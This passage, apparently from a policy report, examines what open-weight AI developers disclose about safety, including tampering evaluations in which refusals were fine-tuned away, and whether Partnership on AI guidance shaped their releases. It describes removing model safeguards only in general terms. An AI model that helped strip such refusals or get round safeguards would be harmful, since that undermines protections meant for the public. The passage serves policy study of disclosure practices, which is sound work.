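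Direct evidence shows that some work stays unpublished. Thinking Machines fine-tuned away Inkling's refusals and must know roughly how long that took, but it did not include the figure in its essay. Pratt and Tanjaya similarly found that, after release, developers collect information they do not share. For the models with blank rows in the 2025 survey, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the work was left unpublished or never done.

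Incentives probably explain the most about what developers disclose. Casper and colleagues write that private companies have limited reason to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, since the research is risky and even good safeguards will be only partly robust. Pratt and Tanjaya add that companies want to protect trade secrets and fear legal or market scrutiny of what they disclose. Actual disclosures are consistent with these incentives. Z.AI's score of 84.5% on a hacking test is both a warning and an advertisement, whereas a statement that a competent programmer can remove the model's refusals in a day would be a warning with no promotional value.

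Incentives also affect which tampering evaluations the public sees. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both reached reassuring conclusions. Published results would tend to be reassuring even if every developer tested honestly, because a company with an alarming result would probably keep the weights private and have no release to document. Two reassuring studies therefore don't show that open-weight models in general remain safe after tampering. Readers would learn more if companies also published the evaluations that led them to hold a model back.

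Vague guidance explains why some disclosures are thin better than it explains why others are missing. Partnership on AI's guidance does not directly ask developers to publish how easily their safeguards can be removed, so a developer could follow it and omit the figure. But it clearly lists testing for circumvention as a baseline practice for advanced open models, and the disclosures for nine of the ten language models did not mention any such test. For information gathered after release, the lack of agreed templates and responsibilities is a bigger problem. Pratt and Tanjaya found that it leads to "finger-pointing", with each organisation expecting another to report.

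### Evidence that the guidance had an effect

A developer can do what a guideline recommends without having read it, so the best evidence of influence would be a developer citing the guideline as a reason for its actions.

Thinking Machines credits Anthropic, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute for research on data filtering, OpenAI for the approach to testing with fine-tuning, and its four outside testers. It does not credit Partnership on AI or NTIA. In this case, a competitor's worked example seems to have had more influence than guidelines, perhaps because OpenAI had shown in detail how to run the test.

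The release of GLM-5.3 closely matches the Partnership on AI's advice to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access, but the evidence that the advice influenced it is weak. Tse and colleagues cite Srikumar and colleagues' 2024 report for the Partnership on AI, which shows that people at Z.AI knew of the organisation's work by November 2026, but the staged release had already taken place in August. Z.AI's stated reason was the danger of the model's hacking skills, and that concern alone could lead a company to a short delay.

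Legal requirements are a strong alternative explanation for Meta's risk disclosures. California has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments since January 2026. In its framework, Meta lists "evolving regulatory requirements" among the reasons it might publish further preparedness reports. A Meta employee was in the working group that drafted the Partnership on AI guidance in 2023, but Meta's big open release in 2025 still came without an assessment.

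The survey allows a rough test of the guidance across several companies. Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all had staff on the working group, and each has a model among the ten surveyed. The documentation for all four models mentions safety data curation, compared with two of the other six. This is consistent with participation having made a difference, but if the six mentions were distributed at random among the ten models, all four companies would receive one about 7% of the time. The four are also large US companies with legal and safety departments, which could explain the difference even if the guidance had no effect. Three of the four documented no tampering evaluations, which are the more demanding practice.
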